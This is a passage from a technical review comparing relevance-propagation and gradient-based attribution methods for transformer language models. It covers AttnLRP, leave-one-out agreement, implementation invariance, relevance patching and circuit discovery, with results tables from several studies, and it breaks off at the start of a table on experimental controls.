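With these rules, the input scores summed to roughly the network's output, apart from small losses to biases. With gradient times input, the total for a digit classifier tended to fall as the class score rose.

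To test the rankings, they replaced every token with a placeholder, restored the original tokens from most to least relevant, and recorded the probability of the correct class. For graph networks, they added nodes instead of tokens. The table shows the area under the curve for five of their nine data collections, where higher is better:

| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | BACE molecules | Emotion in tweets | Semaine dialogues |
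|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.624 | 0.516 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.652 | 0.529 |
| Attention held constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.544 |
| Normalization held constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.735 | 0.593 |
| Both held constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.750 | 0.606 |

Holding both attention and normalization constant gave the best result on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from normalization. Holding only attention constant made the ranking slightly worse on IMDB and BACE. The attention rule mattered more in the test that removes the least relevant tokens first and measures how far the output drifts. On SST-2, the error in this test fell from 2.10 with gradient times input to 1.78 with the normalization rule and 1.56 with both rules. Overall, the 2022 results strongly support holding normalization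 constant, but the evidence for holding attention constant is fairly weak.

### Propagating through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues kept the normalization rule in AttnLRP but objected to leaving the softmax out of the explanation. Their method gives half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. With $p$ for the components of the value vector, and a small stabilizer in the denominator,

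$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij} v_{ip}}{2 y_{jp} + \epsilon} R(y_{jp}), \qquad R(v_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{a_{ij} v_{ip}}{2 y_{jp} + \epsilon} R(y_{jp}).$$

The weights' half then passes through the softmax to the scores:

$$R(u_{ij}) = u_{ij} \left( R(a_{ij}) - a_{ij} \sum_h R(a_{hj}) \right).$$

Each score is itself a product of a query and a key, so these two again get half each.

The even split follows from both a Taylor expansion and the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. The softmax rule is a first-order expansion at the actual scores. It doesn't conserve relevance, because part of the relevance goes to a bias.

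At layer normalization, the same kind of expansion would assign nearly all the relevance to the bias, so they expand around zero instead, which gives the 2022 rule again. Their choices are sensible, but they pick a different reference point for each type of layer, and Sixt and Landgraf criticized this freedom to choose in deep Taylor decomposition.

A head with two positions shows how the treatments differ. Suppose the query is 1, the keys are 1.099 and 0, the values are 2 and −2, and $d = 1$. The attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 1.

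| Method | Value 1 | Value 2 | Key 1 | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 2.648 |
| Attention held constant | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention propagated | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.912 |

The second key is zero, so every method gives it a score of zero. Holding attention constant leaves the values' gradient-times-input scores unchanged and removes the query and key scores. AttnLRP keeps all the scores but multiplies those of the values by one half and those of the query and key by one quarter. Within one head, the two methods and gradient times input therefore differ only in how they weight the same terms.

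In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on an image transformer (ViT-B-16) and several language models. The first three columns of the table show the area between the two removal curves, and the last two show the share of questions where the highest-scoring token was in the correct answer.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2-7B, film reviews | Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
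|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Attention held constant, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Attention held constant, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

On the image model, almost all of the improvement over the 2022 method comes from using the gamma rule in the linear layers. When both methods use the gamma rule, propagating through attention adds only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues used the gamma rule only for image transformers, where gradients are noisy, and saw no noise in language models.

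The gains on Llama 2 are much larger, at about 40% or more. On Mixtral, accuracy nearly doubles, and the older method does worse than gradient times input. But Mixtral also uses a softmax to route tokens among several subnetworks, and Achtibat and colleagues attribute its large gain to these extra nonlinearities. The gain on Flan-T5, which has only standard attention, is just 3 percentage points. The question test also assumes that the model relies only on the answer, which the researchers admit isn't entirely accurate.

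### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

The 2024 tests removed many tokens in sequence. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (Weiqiu You, Siqi Zeng et al., October 2025) examines how well the two rules predict the effect of removing a single token. Measuring that effect directly requires one run of the model per token, while relevance propagation needs only one backward pass.

The experiments used BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer, in versions trained to classify film reviews from SST and IMDB. A token's leave-one-out score is the change in the output for the predicted class when that token is hidden from the attention mechanism. These scores were correlated with each method's scores for every text, and the correlations were averaged. The experiments also included removal tests, in which a larger gap between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing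 the most relevant tokens first is better.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention held constant | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers and ignores the value vectors. The comparison left out gradient times input, the standard linear attribution, so it doesn't show how much either rule improves on that baseline.

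Holding attention constant clearly agrees better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does on SST, but the two rules are nearly tied on IMDB. You et al. suggest that the words in longer reviews overlap more in meaning. On the removal test, AttnLRP is slightly ahead on SST and behind on IMDB. Even on SST, AttnLRP caused the larger drop only when the highest-scoring tokens were removed first; holding attention constant preserved the output better when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed first.

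The leave-one-out ranking did worse than both rules on the removal tests, and on IMDB it scored less than half as much. One likely reason is that it misses the joint effect of words that can stand in for each other. On IMDB, the researchers also removed tokens in blocks of 16 but computed leave-one-out for single tokens. A method can therefore agree closely with leave-one-out and still rank tokens poorly for tests that remove many of them. Ancona and colleagues had found the same limitation in older networks.

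### What might cause the softmax error

You et al. offer two explanations for AttnLRP's lower agreement. One is a structural bias. When all the scores are equal, the softmax still returns uniform positive weights, and they argue that AttnLRP then spreads relevance evenly over inputs whose removal would have almost no effect. This doesn't fit the softmax rule very well, because the rule multiplies by the score and so gives no relevance to scores of exactly zero.

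Their other explanation is linearization error. When the scores are large but similar, the derivatives at that point poorly predict the effect of removing an input. For example, if ten positions all have a score of 5, each gets a weight of 0.1. Setting one score to zero lowers its weight by 0.099, but the tangent predicts a drop of 0.45, more than the entire weight. This explanation seems more plausible, although they didn't measure how often such errors occur in BERT.

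The experiment also can't separate the effect of the softmax rule from the effect of splitting products evenly. Compared with holding attention constant, AttnLRP halves a contribution each time it passes through a value. A contribution that goes through the values in six layers keeps 1/64 of its weight, while one that bypasses attention through the residual connections keeps all of it. This could lower the agreement even if the softmax rule were perfect. You et al. acknowledge that the comparison changes both rules at once, but still conclude that the softmax is a major source of error.

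To find which layers were responsible, they held attention constant in only some of them. On SST, holding it constant in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than holding it constant in every layer, while layers 1 to 6 gave only 0.29. They conclude that the middle and later layers matter most, but the IMDB results support this less well. On IMDB, holding attention constant in the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, and holding it constant in just the last two lowered it to 0.20.

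In the same experiment, holding attention constant in every layer except the first gave an SST removal score of 0.98, compared with 0.79 and 0.83 for the two methods. If propagating through a single layer can change the score by 0.19, the 0.04 gap between the methods is not a good reason to prefer one.

Hiding a token also changes the contributions of the other tokens, because their attention weights grow to sum to 1 again. In the two-position example, hiding the first position lowers the output by $a_1 (v_1 - v_2)$, which is 3, and hiding the second raises it by 1. The scores from holding attention constant, 1.5 and −0.5, are proportional to these effects. But if the second value were 4 instead of −2, hiding the first position would raise the output from 2.5 to 4. Both rules would still give the first position a positive score, because they compare its value with zero rather than with the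 second value, which would replace it.

You and colleagues note limits of their study. It covers one small numerical example, BERT and a simple network without a softmax, and it doesn't compare all possible propagation rules. Hiding tokens may also create unusual inputs. They propose no remedy but suggest that future rules might treat a larger part of the attention computation as one unit.

### The order of multiplication

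Treating a larger block as one unit would also help with implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation. You et al. prove that AttnLRP's rule for products violates this requirement, using the function $f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24 however the factors are grouped.

If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the first split gives 12 to $x_1 x_2$ and 12 to $x_3$, and the second divides the 12 for $x_1 x_2$ equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the network computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ instead, $x_1$ gets 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ share the other 12.

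| Method | Input 1 (value 2) | Input 2 (value 3) | Input 3 (value 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, first pair grouped | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, last pair grouped | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal three-way split | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Leave-one-out and gradient times input pass this test because they depend only on the function, but neither conserves the total. The three-way split passes the test and conserves the total here. Applying Achtibat and colleagues' formula for a product of $N$ factors to all three factors at once gives this split, so the violation comes from applying the rule one pair at a time.

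You et al. then tested whether the effect matters in a trained network. They removed the softmax from a single attention layer, so they could multiply either the queries and keys first or the keys and values first without changing the result. Both versions used the same weights and classified small images of handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP scores of the two versions correlated at only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07.

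Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. An explanation can therefore pass the invariance test and still be inaccurate. The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary transformers, because the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping.

How serious the violation is depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its answer might accept that a different order of operations gets a different explanation. The violation matters more to someone who wants to know which inputs the answer depends on, since a programmer could change the scores by rewriting a line of code without changing the answer.

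You et al. also cite an older counterexample in which rearranging rectifiers changed the LRP scores. This can't happen under the basic rule with biases in the denominator, because on rectifier networks that rule equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function the network computes. Scores depend on the implementation wherever a rule departs from the gradient.

### Gradient times input on a modified network

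Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed exactly where each method departs from the gradient. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, they prove that both methods equal gradient times input on a modified network, apart from the stabilizers. The modified network computes the same outputs but treats certain factors as constants when taking derivatives. Writing $\mathrm{const}(\cdot)$ for such a factor, the replacements are

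| Operation | Attention held constant | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function $g(z)$ | $z \cdot \mathrm{const}(g(z)/z)$ | The same |
| Layer normalization | Constant standard deviation | The same |
| Attention weight times value, $a v$ | $\mathrm{const}(a)\, v$ | $\tfrac{1}{2} a v + \mathrm{const}(\tfrac{1}{2} a v)$ |
| Softmax | Receives no relevance | Unchanged |

In AttnLRP's rule for the product $av$, the derivative with respect to $v$ is $a/2$. Multiplying this by $v$ assigns half of the relevance to $v$, and the same calculation assigns the other half to $a$. The softmax needs no modification because AttnLRP's rule for it is already gradient times input.

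Both methods therefore linearize attention. Holding the weights constant turns the head into a linear layer, and AttnLRP uses the ordinary linear approximation of the softmax. Both differ from plain gradient times input because they suppress or scale down certain derivatives. This form also cut the computing time for AttnLRP roughly in half on BERT and by more than a third on a small Llama model.

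Other researchers have started to use these methods as tools. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score the tokens of multimodal language models. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the modified-gradient form to a forecasting model and uses the average absolute relevance as a stand-in for the average squared derivative. This treats relevance as a measure of sensitivity, although the two can rank inputs very differently. In a linear model, their rankings are guaranteed to match only if the inputs have similar typical sizes.

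### Finding the subject of a verb

To compare the methods, Arras, Puri and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences in which a language model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. Each sentence has at least one noun of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb, which could mislead the model. They used each method to explain the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, for correct predictions only, and checked whether one of the two tokens with the highest attribution scores belonged to the subject.

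| Model | Attention held constant | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.292 |
| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.212 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.262 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.365 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.377 |

Random scores would find the subject about 8% of the time on BERT, 28% on GPT-2 and 24% on Llama. Gradient times input, the standard linear attribution, is close to chance on GPT-2 small, while both propagation rules find the subject in most sentences on every model.

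On BERT-base, however, sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the gradient, identifies the subject as often as AttnLRP does. Multiplying the gradient by the input, which helped relevance in the 2015 image experiments, makes the result much worse here. This may be partly because a token's vector has no natural zero that stands for a missing word.

AttnLRP does better on BERT and Llama, but holding attention constant does better on GPT-2. The best method on GPT-2 was ALTI-Logit, which also holds attention constant and traces relevance back through the attention heads only. Arras, Puri and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the models have mostly similar components. The task does not explain it either. All three models have to pick the right noun among several, so one might expect the queries and keys to matter in each of them, just as the gates carried essential information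 in some of the recurrent networks.

The BERT results also seem to conflict with those of You and colleagues, who found that holding attention constant agreed better with leave-one-out on the same type of model. Both results can be correct, because the tasks and criteria differ. One criterion is whether an attribution marks the subject, the grammatically correct answer, while leave-one-out measures what the model does without a given token.

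### Rules for single operations

AttnLRP's original software needs a separately adapted copy of each supported model. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) try to avoid this with DynamicLRP, which defines a rule for each basic operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. DynamicLRP works on the computation graph, the record of operations that software keeps to calculate derivatives.

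This record often lacks numbers that relevance propagation needs. The derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1, so the software doesn't store the terms, but a propagation rule needs their values to divide relevance among them. DynamicLRP postpones the calculation at such points and continues backward until it can recover the missing values. It then completes the postponed steps without going through the graph again. Lee and Millan Arias prove that its running time grows no faster with network size than that of an ordinary backward pass.

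DynamicLRP has rules for 47 kinds of operation, which covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks for text, images and sound. This shows that it can run on many architectures, but not that its explanations are good. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values, a scheme that Bach and colleagues used in 2015 as an example of a bad rule.

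Even when we work at the level of operations, two programs that compute the same function with different operations can get different scores, as in the example with 2, 3 and 4.

For a removal test on an image transformer, Lee and Millan Arias set DynamicLRP to skip the softmax and send relevance only through the final multiplication in each attention layer. DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, while gradient times input scored about zero. Skipping the softmax therefore did not measurably lower the score, which agrees with the small gain of 0.13 that Achtibat and colleagues found on their image model.

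## Finding the components that matter inside language models

A backward pass with relevance rules scores every neuron it goes through, so the rules can rank a model's internal components as well as its inputs. Researchers use such rankings to look for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a particular behavior. They can check the rankings fairly directly by swapping one component's activation and measuring the effect. In this test, relevance rules clearly beat the plain gradient for some kinds of component and usually make little difference for others.

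### From activation patching to relevance patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which of two people gives the other a drink. The model runs on the original prompt $x$, except that one component $n$ receives the activation it had on the other prompt, $x'$. The component's effect is the change in some number $\mathcal{L}$ computed from the output, for instance the difference between the model's scores for two names:

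$$c(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x).$$

Researchers average this over many pairs of prompts. It measures a real effect, but it takes a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{grad}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}(x).$$

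The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate throughout the swap. It works like gradient times input, but multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations instead of by the input.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, proposed relevance patching, which keeps the formula and replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{rel}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \rho_n(x).$$

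The coefficient $\rho_n$ is the component's relevance divided by its activation, entry by entry. On a plain rectifier network with the basic rule, it equals the gradient and the two methods coincide. The method needs no more passes through the model than attribution patching. These are its rules for transformers:

| Operation | Backward pass | Models in the experiments that used the rule |
|---|---|---|
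| Normalization | Holds the standard deviation (or other scale factor) constant | All |
| Activation function (GELU, SiLU) | Holds the ratio of output to input constant | All |
| Linear layer | Basic rule | All |
| Product with a gate | Halves the gradient | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
| Attention | Holds the attention weights constant | None |

Except for the basic rule, each of these rules either holds a nonlinear factor constant or halves a product, so the backward pass is again linear, with coefficients that depend on the prompt.

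Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule (last row) as available, but they used the ordinary gradient for attention in their experiments. The GPT-2 and Pythia models also have no gates, so on those models relevance patching differs from attribution patching only at normalization layers and activation functions.

### The test on indirect objects

The main experiment used 100 pairs of prompts built from templates such as "After Ben and Anna went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Anna", the indirect object. The other prompt in each pair swaps the two people's roles. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used activation patching to compute the effects in eight models and correlated them with the two estimates.

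They did this for three kinds of component. One is the output of a layer's attention heads. Another is the output of its MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. The last is the residual stream, the running sum to which every attention layer and MLP adds its output. In each cell, the correlation for attribution patching comes first and the one for relevance patching second:

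| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
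| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

Relevance patching comes closer to the measured effects than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching is slightly better. The largest gap is the headline result for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where relevance patching scores 0.956 and attribution patching 0.006. The median gain is 0.44 for MLP outputs, 0.21 for the residual stream and only 0.02 for attention outputs, where attribution patching is usually accurate already. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, neither method scores above 0.63 for any kind of component.

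This is some of the best evidence for relevance rules, since the comparison includes the plain gradient and the target is a measured effect. But correlation ignores scale, so estimates that are all double the true effect would still give a correlation of 1. It can also depend mostly on a few components with large effects. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching poorly estimates the effect of the first MLP, which works as an extension of the word embedding. If that layer's effect is much larger than the others, this one bad estimate is enough to make the correlation low. The prompts also all come from three templates for a single task.

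### Which rule produces the gain

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test their rules one at a time, but on GPT-2 and Pythia the gain must come from the normalization rule, the activation-function rule, or both.

A small example shows how the normalization rule could help. Suppose normalization divides a vector by its length, and the output is the first entry of the result. If the original vector is (5, 0), the output is 1.

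| Patched vector | Actual change | Gradient's estimate | Estimate with length held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4): same length, new direction | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| (4, 0): same direction, shorter | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

If the patch turns the vector without changing its length, holding the length constant gives the exact answer, while the gradient predicts no change. Swapping the residual stream between two similar prompts is probably close to this case, because the two vectors should have similar lengths. That would explain why relevance patching improved the residual-stream estimates on all eight models. An MLP output that makes up most of the residual stream, as the first MLP's might, should behave the same way.

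If the patch only shortens the vector, normalization undoes the change and the gradient is right. This also happens in real models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that removes an attention head and freezes everything after it except the normalization factor. Normalization then amplifies what is left and restores a significant part of the lost output. Activation patching includes this effect, but the relevance rule leaves it out.

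The activation-function rule seems less able to explain gains of this size. Suppose a patch raises the pre-activation of a GELU neuron from −2 to 2, which raises its output by 2. Using the slope at −2 gives a predicted fall of 0.34, while using the ratio of output to input gives a predicted rise of 0.09. The ratio gives the right sign, but neither estimate is close to the actual change. In the *MambaLRP* experiments, dropping the equivalent rule also made little difference.

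One result doesn't fit this account. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares attribution patching on GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without layer normalization. The residual-stream estimates were no more accurate without normalization, which suggests that other nonlinearities cause most of the error. Fine-tuning may have reorganized the network's computation, though, so normalization could still be the main cause in the original model. Switching off each rule separately in relevance patching would be an easy way to test this.

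The closest thing to such a test uses a related method. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) combine constant normalization with halved products and a modified softmax gradient. They report that the first two changes gain considerably more together than either does alone. That extra gain can't explain the results on GPT-2 and Pythia, where relevance patching didn't halve products.

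Their argument for halving the gradient estimate also depends on the size of the patch. In their example, an input $X = 3$ feeds both factors of a product, $4X \cdot 5X = 180$. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180. The gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the input once through each factor, and halving it gives the right answer. But if the patch only lowers $X$ to 2.9, the product falls by 11.8, while the gradient predicts 12 and the halved gradient predicts 6. For positive values of $X$, halving improves the estimate only if the patch cuts $X$ by more than half. Like the ratio rule for activation functions, halving suits a comparison with zero better than one with a similar prompt.

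Edin and colleagues instead aim to measure the effect of changing several components at once. They show that a single attention score can look unimportant because the softmax moves its weight to another position that holds similar information. For instance, if two positions share the attention equally and have the same value, the output changes only when both are removed. They keep the gradient of such scores from vanishing by raising the softmax temperature in the backward pass, which flattens the attention weights.

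Edin and colleagues' method was built for joint effects and can do badly on single ones. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested it on individual attention heads, measuring the error on the five heads with the largest effects, relative to the range of all effects. The method did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. Unlike a correlation, this error increases when estimates are too small, so halving may account for part of the difference. Zhang and Wang did not test relevance patching, and its rules do not change the softmax gradient, so the result only suggests that it might also do badly on single effects.

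They also looked for the source of the error in attribution patching. If $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the leading error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta.$$

This curvature comes mostly from the network after the patched component. Across three models, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function and practically uncorrelated with it. Zhang and Wang therefore compute the missing term by differentiating the gradient again. On the same GPT-2 task, this reduced the error from 18.1% to 12.0%, and splitting the swap into five steps reduced it to 3.0%. Integrated Gradients reached 3.3% with the same number of backward passes. Both corrections need separate passes for each head, whereas relevance patching scores every component in a single pass. But the results show that ordinary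 derivatives can recover the nonlinear part of a component's effect without a propagation rule.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

A good ranking of components should also identify a set that can do the task without the rest of the model. To test this, researchers keep the highest-scoring components and set all others to their average activations. Let $\mathcal{L}(C)$ be the result with only the circuit $C$ intact, $\mathcal{L}(M)$ the result for the full model, and $\mathcal{L}(\emptyset)$ the result with everything averaged. The circuit's faithfulness is

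$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(C) - \mathcal{L}(\emptyset)}{\mathcal{L}(M) - \mathcal{L}(\emptyset)}.$$

A perfect circuit scores 1. The same formula applied to everything outside the circuit, known as completeness, should give 0.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this test to compare relevance patching with Integrated Gradients on Pythia-70M. The model had to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject in phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They built circuits from neurons and from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few active features. They found the circuits using 300 examples and tested them on 100 others.

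Relevance patching and Integrated Gradients gave about equally faithful circuits, though relevance patching did somewhat better on neurons. Its advantage was mainly in computing time, since it needed one backward pass while Integrated Gradients needed ten steps along its path. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

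*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage on Llama 3.1 8B. Arora, Wu and colleagues developed the method at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, but also held the attention weights constant. They halved the product in each gated MLP because each one would otherwise double a contribution, and a contribution that passed through ten of them would count 1,024 times.

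Relevance patching and Integrated Gradients were compared on a similar agreement task, with 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated Gradients needed more neurons for the same result, despite using ten backward passes. Relevance patching helped less with sparse-autoencoder features, and it brought no improvement for features of the residual stream.

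The choice of units mattered at least as much as the attribution method. Earlier studies treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller even with Integrated Gradients. Relevance patching then closed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

They repeated the test without paired sentences, replacing the second prompt's activation with zero. The formula then reduces to activation times coefficient, which is ordinary LRP relevance at a hidden neuron. Relevance patching again needed fewer neurons than Integrated Gradients. This is perhaps the fairest setting for the LRP rules, because they are designed for a comparison with zero.

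In a case study, Arora and colleagues traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model outputs the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model output capitals of other states. Scaling a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. These interventions on the original model confirm that the neurons matter, but they don't show that another attribution method would have missed them.

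The comparison with plain attribution patching is less favorable on a public test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses attention heads and whole MLPs as components and scores the connections between them. It measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. These are the results for Llama 3.1:

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
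|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Relevance patching | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

On average, relevance patching only ties with the plain gradient on this benchmark, although Arora and colleagues call it the best attribution method there. They report the best of several variants of relevance patching, while the other methods' scores come from the benchmark's original paper. So the large gains in the indirect-object experiment don't automatically lead to better circuits.

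### Different circuits for the same task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing a task's circuit hurts performance on that task more than on others. They used relevance patching and a version of attribution patching with Integrated Gradients to score components in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. A task's circuit consists of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of its 1,000 examples.

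| Measure | Heads and MLPs, Integrated Gradients | Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | Neurons, Integrated Gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

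Circuits made of heads and MLPs are consistent but hardly specific, and circuits made of neurons are the reverse. This holds for both attribution methods, so it probably has more to do with the size of the units than with the backward pass. The neuron circuits for the indirect-object task are an exception, since removing them left the models' accuracy on that task unchanged, although relevance patching first did so well on it.

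To check whether the circuits matter, Li and Subramani compared removing them with removing random components of the same number and type. For heads and MLPs, the additional drop in accuracy from removing the circuit averaged 56% of the original accuracy with Integrated Gradients and 11% with relevance patching. The Integrated Gradients circuits contain more components from early layers, and those of the two Gemma models consist almost entirely of MLPs. Removing such components may break the model for every task, which would explain both the larger drop and why these circuits are so unspecific.

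The two methods also disagree about which components matter. On the same task, their circuits of heads and MLPs had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no shared components. Integrated Gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. So when two circuits come from different attribution methods, a difference between them is little evidence that the model handles two tasks differently. Li and Subramani did not run activation patching on these tasks, so it is unclear which method comes closer to the effects that patching would measure.

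## What a comparison with sensitivity analysis can and cannot establish

Relevance maps beat sensitivity maps in most of the early experiments. But the two kinds of map differ in at least five ways, and a win doesn't show which difference produced it:

- A relevance score includes the input's value, while a sensitivity score uses only the derivative.
- Sensitivity maps usually combine a pixel's color channels (or a word vector's components) with a norm, which discards the sign. Relevance maps add them up with their signs.
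- At an activation function, sensitivity analysis uses the slope and the basic rule uses the ratio of output to input.
- The alpha-beta, positive-only and gamma rules weight positive and negative contributions differently.
- At normalization layers, gates and attention, relevance rules hold some factors constant or split products, while the gradient includes every derivative.

Multiplying the gradient by the input and summing over channels, with signs kept, can by itself reverse a ranking of pixels, and it requires only an ordinary gradient. Suppose pixel A has values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 in its three channels and derivatives of 2, −2 and 1, while pixel B has a value of 0.4 and a derivative of 1 in every channel. Ranking by the norm of the gradient puts A first, with 3 against about 1.7 for B, but the signed sum of input times gradient puts B first, with 1.2 against 0.2 for A.

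| Score | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the derivatives | 3 | 1.73 |
| Norm of derivative times value | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| Signed sum of derivative times value | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In a linear model, blacking out pixel A lowers the output by 0.2 and blacking out pixel B lowers it by 1.2. The signed sum gets this right. Multiplying by the input but still keeping the norm doesn't help here, so a researcher who compared only the first and last rows could easily credit the wrong step.

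### Controls

One can separate these factors by starting with the sensitivity map and making one change at a time: multiplying by the input, replacing the norm with a signed sum, switching to the basic rule, and then altering a single rule. The image fill, the layer and the treatment of biases should stay the same. The table shows which of these controls the main experiments included.

| Experiment | Sensitivity | Gradient times input | Basic or epsilon rule | Rule changed alone |
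|---|---|---|---|---|
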